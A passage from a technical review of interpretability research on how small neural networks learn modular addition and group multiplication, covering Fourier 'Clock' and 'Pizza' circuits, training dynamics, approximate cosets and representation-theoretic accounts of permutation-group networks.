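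The theorem assumes squaring neurons and also, as *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* notes, a non-standard measure of the size of the weights. This measure adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squared weights. The theorem describes the best possible weights but does not show that training reaches them.

The same 2026 paper connects the theorem to the start of ordinary training. For one pair of numbers, the loss is

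log(Σ e^(logit)) − logit of the right answer

where the sum runs over all p possible answers. If every logit is close to zero, e^x is approximately 1 + x, and the loss is approximately

log p − (logit of the right answer − average logit)

Lowering the loss at this stage therefore means raising the right answer's logit above the average logit. This difference is an average version of the margin that Morwani and colleagues studied. The approximation fails later in training, when the logits are large. A separate calculation in the paper supports the claim about using every frequency. With modulus 23, 128 neurons and weights of fixed size, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven.

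### How each neuron ends up with one frequency

A neuron's random starting weights contain some of every frequency. To see how one of them takes over, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* follows each frequency separately through training. Let α be its size in the neuron's input weights and β its size in the output weights. The misalignment D is twice the phase of the input wave minus the phase of the output wave, so D is zero when the output angle is double the input angle, as in the squaring construction. For squaring neurons with very small starting weights, trained on all pairs, the equations are approximately

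rate of change of α = 2p · αβ · cos D

rate of change of β = p · α² · cos D

rate of change of D = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

If α and β start equal, the last equation moves D towards zero. As D shrinks, cos D approaches 1 and the wave grows faster. Its growth rate also increases with its size, so small advantages become large ones. Suppose two frequencies in one neuron are both perfectly aligned, with α = √2 · β, and one starts at 80% of the size of the other. Under these equations, by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown less than fivefold, so the larger is now 26 times the size of the smaller.

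The paper calls this a lottery because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. It proves that if all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably wins. The equations and simulations also show an advantage for frequencies that start larger, but the proof doesn't cover this. With ReLU, the winning frequency dominates less completely because some weight goes to its multiples.

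Each neuron in this analysis has its own input weights, and frequencies compete separately within each neuron. In experiments with 512 neurons and modulus 23, all eleven frequencies won in at least one neuron. This makes it harder to explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied kept only five of its 56 frequencies. One possible reason is that all of its neurons depend on the same embedding table, so a frequency that disappears from the table is lost to all of them.

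The competition equations also assume from the start that Fourier waves are the right components to split the weights into. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data.

In addition modulo 5, if the first number a is 1, then the second number b = 0 gives the answer 1, b = 1 gives 2, and so on until b = 4 gives 0. In a table with a row for each b and a column for each answer, the correct entries form a diagonal shifted by one place. Every other value of a gives the same diagonal with a different shift. Wang and colleagues show that if the starting weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through such tables.

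As matrices, these tables all shift a list of p numbers cyclically, and they can be applied in any order with the same result. The shifts therefore share a set of lists that each shift only multiplies by a constant. Since this holds for a shift by one place, each entry of such a list must be a fixed multiple ω of the entry before it. After p steps the list returns to its first entry, so ω^p = 1. The lists that satisfy this are exactly the Fourier waves (in complex form, which combines a cosine and a sine), so the analysis does not need to assume waves. As a result, training acts on each frequency separately at first.

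A neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights each contain some amount of a given frequency. Each of these three amounts grows in proportion to the product of the other two and shrinks in proportion to itself because of weight decay. If all three have the same size m and matching phases, that size changes at the rate

C · m² − λ · m

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. The frequency grows only if m is larger than λ/C. Weight decay thus acts as a threshold that most starting waves fail to cross. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, most neurons did shrink towards zero, and the few that grew were dominated by one frequency.

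The derivation assumes a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, and a complete training set without errors. Wang and colleagues estimate the disturbance from missing and mislabelled examples separately. They also trained networks on 80% of the pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network learned all the labels, including the random ones, and got none of the test pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it learned all the labels and also generalised. At 0.0005, it generalised and forgot the random labels. This is what one would expect from the efficiency account, since a random label can only be memorised and storing it takes weight.

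### When the algorithm first exists

Nanda and colleagues hold that the Fourier circuit begins to form after memorisation. Because restricted loss stays high up to epoch 1,400, they conclude that the network does not use its eventual frequencies before then. Two of the 2026 studies find the algorithm's structure earlier.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports a grokking run with modulus 23, in which a network without attention was trained on 75% of the pairs. By the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, single frequencies had begun to stand out in the neurons against noise at the other frequencies, which the paper calls a "perturbed Fourier solution". The network already got about 70% of the test pairs right, but only because its design treats a + b and b + a identically. It failed on every pair it had not seen in either order.

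*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* studies ReLU networks with 256 neurons and modulus 97. The method keeps only the strongest frequency in each neuron and the phases of its three waves. It then builds a new network from ideal waves with those frequencies and phases, all at the same strength, using square waves for the input weights and cosines for the output weights. Networks saved when they first reached 99% training accuracy got 0.00% of the unseen pairs right, while the networks rebuilt from them got 85.2%.

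The 85.2% is the relevant figure for timing. The paper's headline result is larger, but it comes from networks that had finished training and never grokked. These networks had 30% of their training labels replaced by wrong ones. They scored 0.40% on unseen pairs, and their rebuilt versions scored 95.8%. This shows that the structure can survive in a network that fails, but not that it comes before success.

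The frequencies and phases must come from the trained network, because the same procedure applied to random weights gives about 1% accuracy, which is chance. But the rebuilding also corrects a good deal. When the new networks kept the original strengths of the waves and the neurons' constants, the early snapshots gave only 37% to 63%, depending on the amount of label noise. These early networks contain most of the information needed for the algorithm, in the sense in which Millière and Buckner's pond contains a word, but their answers to unseen pairs don't yet follow from that information.

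This difference may explain much of the disagreement about timing. Restricted loss keeps each wave at the strength it has in the network, so a faint wave with the right phase hardly lowers it. The rebuilding procedure raises every such wave to full strength. The phases could therefore line up during memorisation, and the waves could become strong enough to matter only afterwards, which is the order the competition equations suggest. However, the studies used different kinds of network, and confirming this would require running both tests on the same snapshots.

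The studies also differ on cleanup. Test loss dropped while the weights were shrinking sharply in the transformer, but while they were still growing in the modulus-23 network. In that network, weight decay shrank the losing frequencies as the winning ones continued to grow. Its weights began to shrink overall only around step 10,000, and test accuracy then rose slowly the rest of the way to 100%. Removing the interference seems to matter in both cases, but shrinking total weight size is not a reliable sign of it.

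It is also unclear how early in training weight decay is needed. The competition equations contain no weight decay, which suggests that phases should line up without it. Yet in the run where Nanda and colleagues switched it off, excluded loss showed no sign of a Fourier circuit. Either the waves never formed, or they were too faint to show up in excluded loss. Extracting the phases from that network could show which happened.

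## Different circuits for the same sum: Clock, Pizza and approximate cosets

The Clock multiplies waves in one number by waves in the other, and attention can do some of this multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what networks learn when attention can't do this. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight. Networks of both kinds learned to answer every unseen pair correctly, and many of them placed the numbers on circles. But fixed attention can only add the two embeddings, so the neurons must do any multiplication afterwards.

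### Averaging two points on a circle

Zhong and colleagues named the circuit they found in the fixed-attention networks the Pizza, because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge. For one frequency k, let φ stand for the angle w_k a and ψ for the angle w_k b. The point halfway between the two numbers has the coordinates

½(cos φ + cos ψ) = cos((φ − ψ)/2) · cos((φ + ψ)/2)

½(sin φ + sin ψ) = cos((φ − ψ)/2) · sin((φ + ψ)/2)

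The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. When this cosine is negative, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, which also makes the two opposite slices agree. Absolute values come close to doing this. For any angle t,

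|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

with an error of at most 0.17. Two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, the formula gives roughly |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b)), and the same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The output weights then work as they do in the Clock, and the logit is

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

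This is the Clock's logit multiplied by an extra factor. The construction with squaring neurons has the same factor, except that the cosine is squared.

As in that construction, the extra factor doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can make the differences between the scores very small. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The pairs have different sums, 8 and 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, so no calculation using only that circle's midpoints can distinguish the pairs.

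When the modulus is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but some come close. One network that Zhong and colleagues examined had its main circles at frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the network can still identify the sum from those two circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, the network got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles.

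The fixed-attention network also had three weaker circles at twice the main frequencies. On a circle with frequency 2k, the midpoint of a and b is at the angle w_k(a + b) without doubling, and the factor in front is cos(w_k(a − b)). This factor is −1 for numbers that are opposite on the main circle, so reversing its sign gives a strong signal where the main circle has none. But these extra circles gave only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they matter more early in training and that weight decay then prunes them.

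### Tests that separate the two circuits

The Pizza and Clock formulas for the logits differ, so researchers can fit both and compare the fits. With one circle kept at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also defined two scores that don't require isolating circles. One, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of the right answers. It is the average standard deviation of these logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by their standard deviation among all pairs. The score is 0 if a − b completely determines these logits and close to 1 if a − b has no effect on them. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

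Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings by taking the average cosine similarity between their gradients. If a network adds the embeddings before doing anything else, the same small change to either one has the same effect on every logit. In a Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the two effects usually differ. The score was 99.4% for the fixed-attention network and 33.4% for the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for a Pizza, and symmetric gradients as grounds for ruling out a Clock.

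They then traced the computation through the weights of another network, with two layers of neurons and no attention. In the first layer, 44 neurons processed its main circle. For an input midpoint at angle t, their combined contribution to one output direction was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), which has the doubled angle that the Pizza algorithm requires. The second layer's ReLU did nothing useful, and removing it slightly lowered the loss.

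### From Pizza to Clock

To find out what decides between the circuits, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention. A network with an attention rate of α uses α times its ordinary attention plus 1 − α times the fixed kind. In networks with a width of 128 (the length of the embedding vectors), the circuit clearly changed from Pizza to Clock as α rose. Wider networks changed at higher rates, and the boundary between the two regions was almost a straight line. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that widening a network makes its layers of neurons more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they found a Pizza in a network with fully ordinary attention.

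Because the change is continuous, they expect some networks to be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They infer this from intermediate scores and do not examine the circuits of such a network. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed may be a hybrid. At the three key frequencies where its attention supplies no products, it adds the information about the two numbers before the ReLU, as a Pizza does, but its outputs don't match a Pizza's. A pure wave in a + b can explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance of the same wave multiplied by the Pizza's factor, and Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 97% at those frequencies.

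Many networks also fit neither name because their embeddings did not count as circular. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if the four directions in which its embeddings vary most were almost pure waves. Among transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer passed, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The threshold is strict, so a network that mixes two frequencies in one direction would fail even if it used nothing but waves. Still, these figures are a reason for some caution about the claim in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that circular embeddings and output weights are a robust regularity of modular addition. The regularity is notable because neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers, predicts that the output weights for p answers spread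 out over p − 1 dimensions instead of two.

### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same overall strategy. They start from single neurons. In the first layer of every kind of network they trained, the total that enters a neuron's ReLU is usually close to

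cos(w_k a + θ₁) + cos(w_k b + θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the neuron's own starting angles. They call this a simple neuron. Training does not always produce one. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a ReLU neuron trained entirely by itself need not settle on a single frequency.

With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave cos(2π · 11a/66) is the same as cos(2πa/6), so it repeats every six numbers. It equals 1 at the 11 multiples of 6 from 0 to 60, which form a coset, a set of remainders that differ by multiples of a fixed step. The wave equals 0.5 at numbers one above or one below a multiple of 6, and it is negative everywhere else. A ReLU neuron that receives this wave therefore responds to three complete cosets and gives the same output for every number in a given coset.

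With modulus 67 and the same frequency, the pattern is no longer exact. A step of 6 moves the wave through 66/67 of a turn, so the numbers that formed a coset for modulus 66 now get gradually weaker responses. The wave equals 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.982 at 12, and it drops to 0.59 by 60.

An approximate coset is a run of numbers that are close together in this sense. If the frequency f and the modulus n have no common factor, let d be the number for which f · d leaves a remainder of 1 modulo n. Each step of d then moves the wave by 1/n of a turn. An approximate coset around c is the set

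{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

for some numbers of steps k₁ and k₂. For frequency 11 and modulus 67, d is 61, which is the same as stepping back by 6, and the wave is positive on the 33 numbers within 16 steps of 0. If f and n do have a common factor, the definition is the same except that each position on the path is a whole coset.

McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons activate on approximate cosets. The proof is short because, as they acknowledge, the definition fits any cosine wave. Their substantial claim is the empirical one that trained neurons are close to such waves.

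### The approximate Chinese Remainder template

By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if n is a product of numbers with no common factors, a sum's remainders when divided by those numbers determine its remainder when divided by n. For example, 91 = 7 × 13. A sum that leaves 3 when divided by 7 is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 in both lists is 10, so the sum leaves 10 when divided by 91.

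The proposed template replaces these exact sets with approximate ones:

1. Choose a number of frequencies on the order of log n, at random.
2. For each frequency, make neurons with different starting angles, so that they pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.
3. Add up their contributions to the logits. The right answer is in all of the active sets, and a wrong answer is in only some of them.

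Unlike the original theorem, this also works when n is prime and has no smaller factors to use.

A theorem in the paper justifies the number of frequencies. Suppose that the logit for each answer is a sum of m cosines, as in the Clock formula with equal coefficients, and that the frequencies are random. The right answer then scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm, provided that

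m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ρ and δ are between 0 and 1. The number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of n because each new frequency multiplies the chance that a given wrong answer still looks right by a factor below one, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the formula requires six frequencies. A modulus a thousand times larger requires 14. The guarantee is cautious. It promises a gap of only 1.2 with six frequencies at modulus 113, whereas the five that Nanda and colleagues found give a gap of about 2.4 when weighted equally.

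McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers with fixed and ordinary attention and on networks without attention, all with one to four layers. They varied the training settings and used moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, with primes, powers of two and other composite numbers among them. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. Networks trained on modulus 66 favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, but often learned only one of these, alongside others that don't divide the modulus.

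In networks without attention, replacing every neuron in every layer with its fitted waves preserved full accuracy. In transformers, simple neurons were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a + b.

These experiments also bear on why some networks keep only a few of the possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks with neither attention nor a trainable embedding learn every frequency. Adding a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, which fits the explanation based on a shared embedding table. But adding a second layer of neurons instead has the same effect, so a shared table can't be the whole explanation. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

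### Discs and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claiming that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. Their argument depends on the two starting angles of a simple neuron, θ₁ and θ₂. If these are equal in every neuron of one frequency, the totals entering those neurons depend on a and b only through cos φ + cos ψ and sin φ + sin ψ. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the angles are independent, the neurons preserve all four coordinates of the two numbers. Each number then has its own circle, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

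They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59. Two designs were the transformers with fixed and ordinary attention. The other two had no attention; one added the two embeddings, and the other placed them side by side. The side-by-side design formed tori, and the other three mostly formed discs. In both kinds of transformer, neurons usually responded most strongly close to a = b, and the locations of these peaks were nearly indistinguishable between the two. Even a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published had a disc in the group of neurons examined.

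The torus also shows that high distance irrelevance does not prove that a network multiplies with attention. Wang and colleagues prove that ReLU neurons with independent starting angles give the right answer with probability approaching 1 as their number grows. Changing a or b only shifts angles that are already spread evenly around the circle. The average logit therefore depends on a + b − c and not on a − b, as it does in a Clock, even though this construction uses no attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both earlier scores only measure whether a network's neurons have different starting angles for the two inputs.

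Their case against the Clock is weaker than their case for the disc. The theorem about discs and tori assumes simple neurons, whose inputs contain no products, and this assumption already excludes the Clock. The case against it therefore depends on measurements, which are mixed. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks receive products in addition to simple waves. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of inputs and answers, they found a difference between the two kinds of transformer that they describe in their table as "very strong". The ranges overlapped, so the score can't classify every network, but the two populations differ. Ordinary attention can also produce a Pizza, as it did at a width of 1,024, so comparing the two designs doesn't exactly compare the two circuits.

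### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connected points. Programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures, and by the same standard Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues count them as two algorithms because their definition of an algorithm includes how a network combines the two positions. More experiments of the same kind would not settle which definition is right, but researchers can compare the two descriptions by their predictions.

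The template predicts that the number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus, that each neuron responds to an approximate coset, and that networks tend to use exact cosets where these exist. It applies even to designs that nobody has examined circle by circle. But the theorem assumes logits without the Pizza's extra factor, so it doesn't show how many frequencies a Pizza needs to cover its nearly opposite pairs. The template also doesn't predict that deleting all but one circle will ruin the answers for particular values of a − b in one network and not in another. The circuit-level description predicts these failures, as well as the effects of small changes to the embeddings.

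McCracken and colleagues have no theory of how many neurons each frequency needs, and the template doesn't determine the starting angles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds that in two-layer ReLU networks, the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread starting angles and nearly equal strength.

"One algorithm" fairly describes the overall strategy, but the circuits that implement it fail in different ways when damaged. A detailed result from one network, such as the effect of removing one frequency, therefore can't be assumed to hold in another just because both use that strategy.

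### The circuit in other kinds of model

The best evidence that products of waves can form before the neurons comes from a diffusion model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, the letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, and a one-layer diffusion transformer draws the letter for the sum. With one fixed image per letter, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose late, as in grokking. The attention weights and the information they carry contained waves of frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. In the neurons' inputs, before the nonlinear function, products of two waves dominated and waves in one number had largely disappeared. With simple neurons, waves in one number would dominate instead. Along the directions for the sum, the addition formulas explained 87% to 96% of the variance, again above the Pizza's limit of 81%.

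This looks like a Clock, although the study did not measure distance irrelevance or gradient symmetricity. Its method for finding those directions also has a weakness. A diffusion model has no logits, so instead of reading the directions from output weights, the researchers estimated them from activations recorded while the model was given the correct answer's image as input.

With 256 different images per letter, the model learned the task only after the researchers added a layer of neurons before the attention. This layer sorted the images by letter, and the model then reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. To find out when the model does the arithmetic, they inserted a partly noisy image of a wrong answer at different points in the 50 steps of image generation. The model could replace this image with the right letter early on, but never did so from step 20 onward. At about the same time,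 the waves inside the model stopped being concentrated in a few frequencies. Across several moduli and two sets of handwritten characters, the point where this concentration fell fastest was closely correlated with the point where correction failed (R² = 0.84).

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained transformers for modulus 113 with internal weights limited to two or three values but unrestricted embeddings and output weights, hoping they would learn a simpler, discrete method. The networks still grokked with weight decay, and their embeddings and logits still had a few dominant frequencies, but with more noise. Polynomials in one frequency also explained the two-valued network's neurons less well. Li concludes that such networks are no easier to interpret and says that the evidence doesn't establish which algorithm they learned.

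## The same algorithm for other groups

The networks described so far all add numbers modulo some p, which can be done by rotating around a circle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied tasks with no obvious circle, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. They concluded that the Fourier algorithm is one case of a procedure that works for a whole class of operations. Mathematicians have already listed the basic forms the procedure can take for each operation, so Chughtai and colleagues could also check whether separately trained networks learn the same forms.

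### Groups and their matrices

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations. Doing one permutation after another gives another permutation. Let ab mean doing b first and then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 moves the first object to place 3, but reversing the order of the swaps moves it to place 2.

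A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element that undoes it. The remainders from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, written C₁₁₃, in which 0 is the identity and 108 is the inverse of 5. The permutations of five objects also form a group, written S₅.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. For remainders, a natural choice is the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle w_k a, with rows (cos(w_k a), −sin(w_k a)) and (sin(w_k a), cos(w_k a)). By the addition formulas, the product of the matrices for a and b is the rotation matrix for a + b. Each frequency k gives a different representation.

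Some representations are smaller ones placed side by side. Those that can't be split this way are irreducible, and every finite group has finitely many of them. S₅ has seven. The trivial one assigns 1 to every permutation, so it is useless for computation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation starts from the 5 × 5 matrices that permute five coordinates. These matrices leave any list of five equal numbers unchanged, and splitting off that direction leaves four dimensions. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation, the sign-standard one. Of the remaining three, two have five dimensions and one has six.

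### Scoring answers by the trace

The procedure that Chughtai and colleagues propose has three steps, where ρ(a) is the matrix for a:

1. Turn the inputs into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab and the product is the identity matrix, whose trace equals the dimension of the representation. No other matrix in the representation has a trace as high. Repeating any element of a finite group enough times leads back to the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix all have size 1, and their sum, the trace, equals the dimension only if they all equal 1. In a faithful representation, different elements always have different matrices, so only the right answer gets the top score. The sign representation is not faithful, and with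 it 60 of the 120 answers tie for the top score.

For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score. The key frequencies of an addition network therefore correspond to the irreducible representations it uses.

In the standard representation of S₅, the trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The score of c is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4. The closest wrong answers differ from it by one swap, so they agree with it on three objects and score 2. A swap also flips a permutation's sign between 1 and −1, so the sign representation helps distinguish these wrong answers from the right one.

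### A network trained on permutations

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network without attention on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations in S₅. The network has separate embeddings for a and b, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 120 logits. Like the addition networks, it memorised the training pairs early and generalised much later, around epoch 100,000.

Of the six nontrivial representations, only the sign and standard ones correlated with the logits. Their two traces explained 84.8% of the variance. Replacing the logits with this two-term formula lowered the test loss by 70%, much as in the addition network. The embeddings also contained almost only entries of the sign and standard matrices. They occupied just 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrix.

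Of the neurons, 7 handled only the sign representation, 119 handled only the standard one and 2 never fired. The entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons' activations. Most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. But removing the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that equal scores for all answers would give. Removing the sign's contribution instead raised it to 0.0009. Removing ρ(a), ρ(b) and the remainder made no difference.

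Chughtai and colleagues could fully explain the multiplication only for the sign neurons. If s and t are each 1 or −1, then |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st, which four ReLU neurons can compute. They expected the network to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in a similar way but did not show how.

### What varied between runs

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality claim. The strong form is that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. The weak form is that these networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

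To see which form holds, they trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five. For each group they used four random seeds (sets of random starting weights) with and without attention. For every group, a few representations explained an average of at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights. Removing the ρ(ab) terms always raised the loss above that of guessing.

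The opposite test, keeping only those terms, went less well for modular addition. In transformers trained on modulus 118, it raised the average loss from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26. That is still far better than guessing, but it suggests that the formula leaves out something these networks use.

The choice of representations was much less consistent. Across 50 seeds on S₅, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations. They learned the sign-standard and the two five-dimensional representations less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Transformers used fewer representations than networks without attention, despite having more parameters.

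Networks commonly learned five-dimensional representations, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to favour representations with fewer dimensions. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than the sign-standard one, even though the sign-standard one has the same dimension and gives a lower loss for weights of the same size. The researchers took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. In the first network they analysed, they had found only two of the six possible circuits.

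The threshold for counting a representation as learned was low (a correlation of 0.005 with the logits), so some of the variation may involve representations that contributed almost nothing. The preference for the standard representation would still need an explanation even with a stricter threshold.

### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ and S₆ and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the network checks which cosets the product belongs to and never multiplies matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation.

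The 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S₅. The 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 3 are one of its cosets. Stander and colleagues compared how much each neuron's inputs varied within the cosets of a subgroup with how much they varied overall. They did this for all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆. For more than 99% of neurons, the inputs varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, and for most of these neurons the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the overall variation.

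In one example, a neuron tests whether ab sends object 1 to place 5. Permutation b moves the object to some middle place, and a has to move whatever is there to place 5. Depending on where b sends object 1, it adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input. Permutation a adds the same numbers with opposite signs, depending on which place it moves to place 5. The total is zero exactly when these two places match, which means that ab sends object 1 to place 5. The ReLU removes negative totals, so another neuron with all signs reversed has to cover those cases. The 25 combinations of object and place together identify every permutation.

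Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix procedure fits this account equally well. On their account, the logits should correlate with the trace because, for the standard representation, both depend on how many objects ab and c send to the same place. They looked for matrices in the embeddings and for matrix multiplication in the neurons, and found neither outside the sign representation. They also list observations that the matrix procedure doesn't predict, such as inputs that are constant on cosets. In addition, neurons concentrated on the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, whereas the correlation was about zero for neurons that often shared a representation but not a subgroup. Chughtai and colleagues had seen the embeddings cluster into cosets in a two-dimensional plot but were not sure the clusters meant anything.

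To test their account, Stander and colleagues altered 128 networks trained on S₅. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if all that matters is whether the total is zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets a single neuron respond to negative totals as well, lowered the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

### One circuit behind both accounts

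Other circuits would pass the same tests. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks that add modulo 53 and found effects in the same direction. Since 53 is prime, C₅₃ has no subgroups to supply cosets, other than itself and the identity alone. (The approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues do exist there, but Stander and colleagues' account uses exact ones.)

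Wu and colleagues also found structure in the S₅ networks that both earlier groups had missed. The standard representation moves points around in four-dimensional space, and it permutes five evenly spaced points among themselves. These points are the corners of a four-dimensional version of the tetrahedron, and each corresponds to one of the five places. Wu and colleagues call any set of points that a representation permutes among themselves a ρ-set.

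They found that a complete circuit has a neuron, or a few neurons acting as one, for every pair of corners p and q. It also has one direction in the four-dimensional space that all its neurons share. If the height of a corner is its position along that direction, the neuron for p and q works as follows:

- Its input is the height of the corner that a moves to p, minus the height of the corner to which b moves q.
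- Its output lowers the logits of answers that move q to p, relative to those of other answers.

The input is zero when ab moves q to p, so the neuron never lowers the right answer's score. This is again a coset neuron, and the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the heights of the five corners. The heights are also weighted sums of entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Neither description specified how the weights of different neurons combine to give the right answer the highest score.

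Adding up the 25 pairs shows how the circuit scores an answer c. Each object has two middle places to compare: the one it reaches after b, and the one from which a would send it where c does. The logit of c is lower than that of the right answer by half the sum, over the five objects, of the height differences between these two places. With the heights above, an answer that differs from the right one by one swap has a logit 2 to 8 lower, depending on which objects it swaps. The trace gives all such answers the same score, so it can only approximate this circuit's logits.

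The circuit also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than the sign-standard one. The smallest ρ-set of the sign-standard representation has ten points, so a complete circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons, compared with 5² = 25 for the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had only 128 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that, across all the representations of S₅, the size of the smallest ρ-set predicts how often networks learn each one, while the dimension does not.

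To test their explanation, they turned it into a proof about the network's accuracy. Running a network on all 14,400 inputs gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a good explanation should allow a shortcut. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The margin between right and wrong answers in this network is the same for every pair of inputs, so the program needs to run it only once. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

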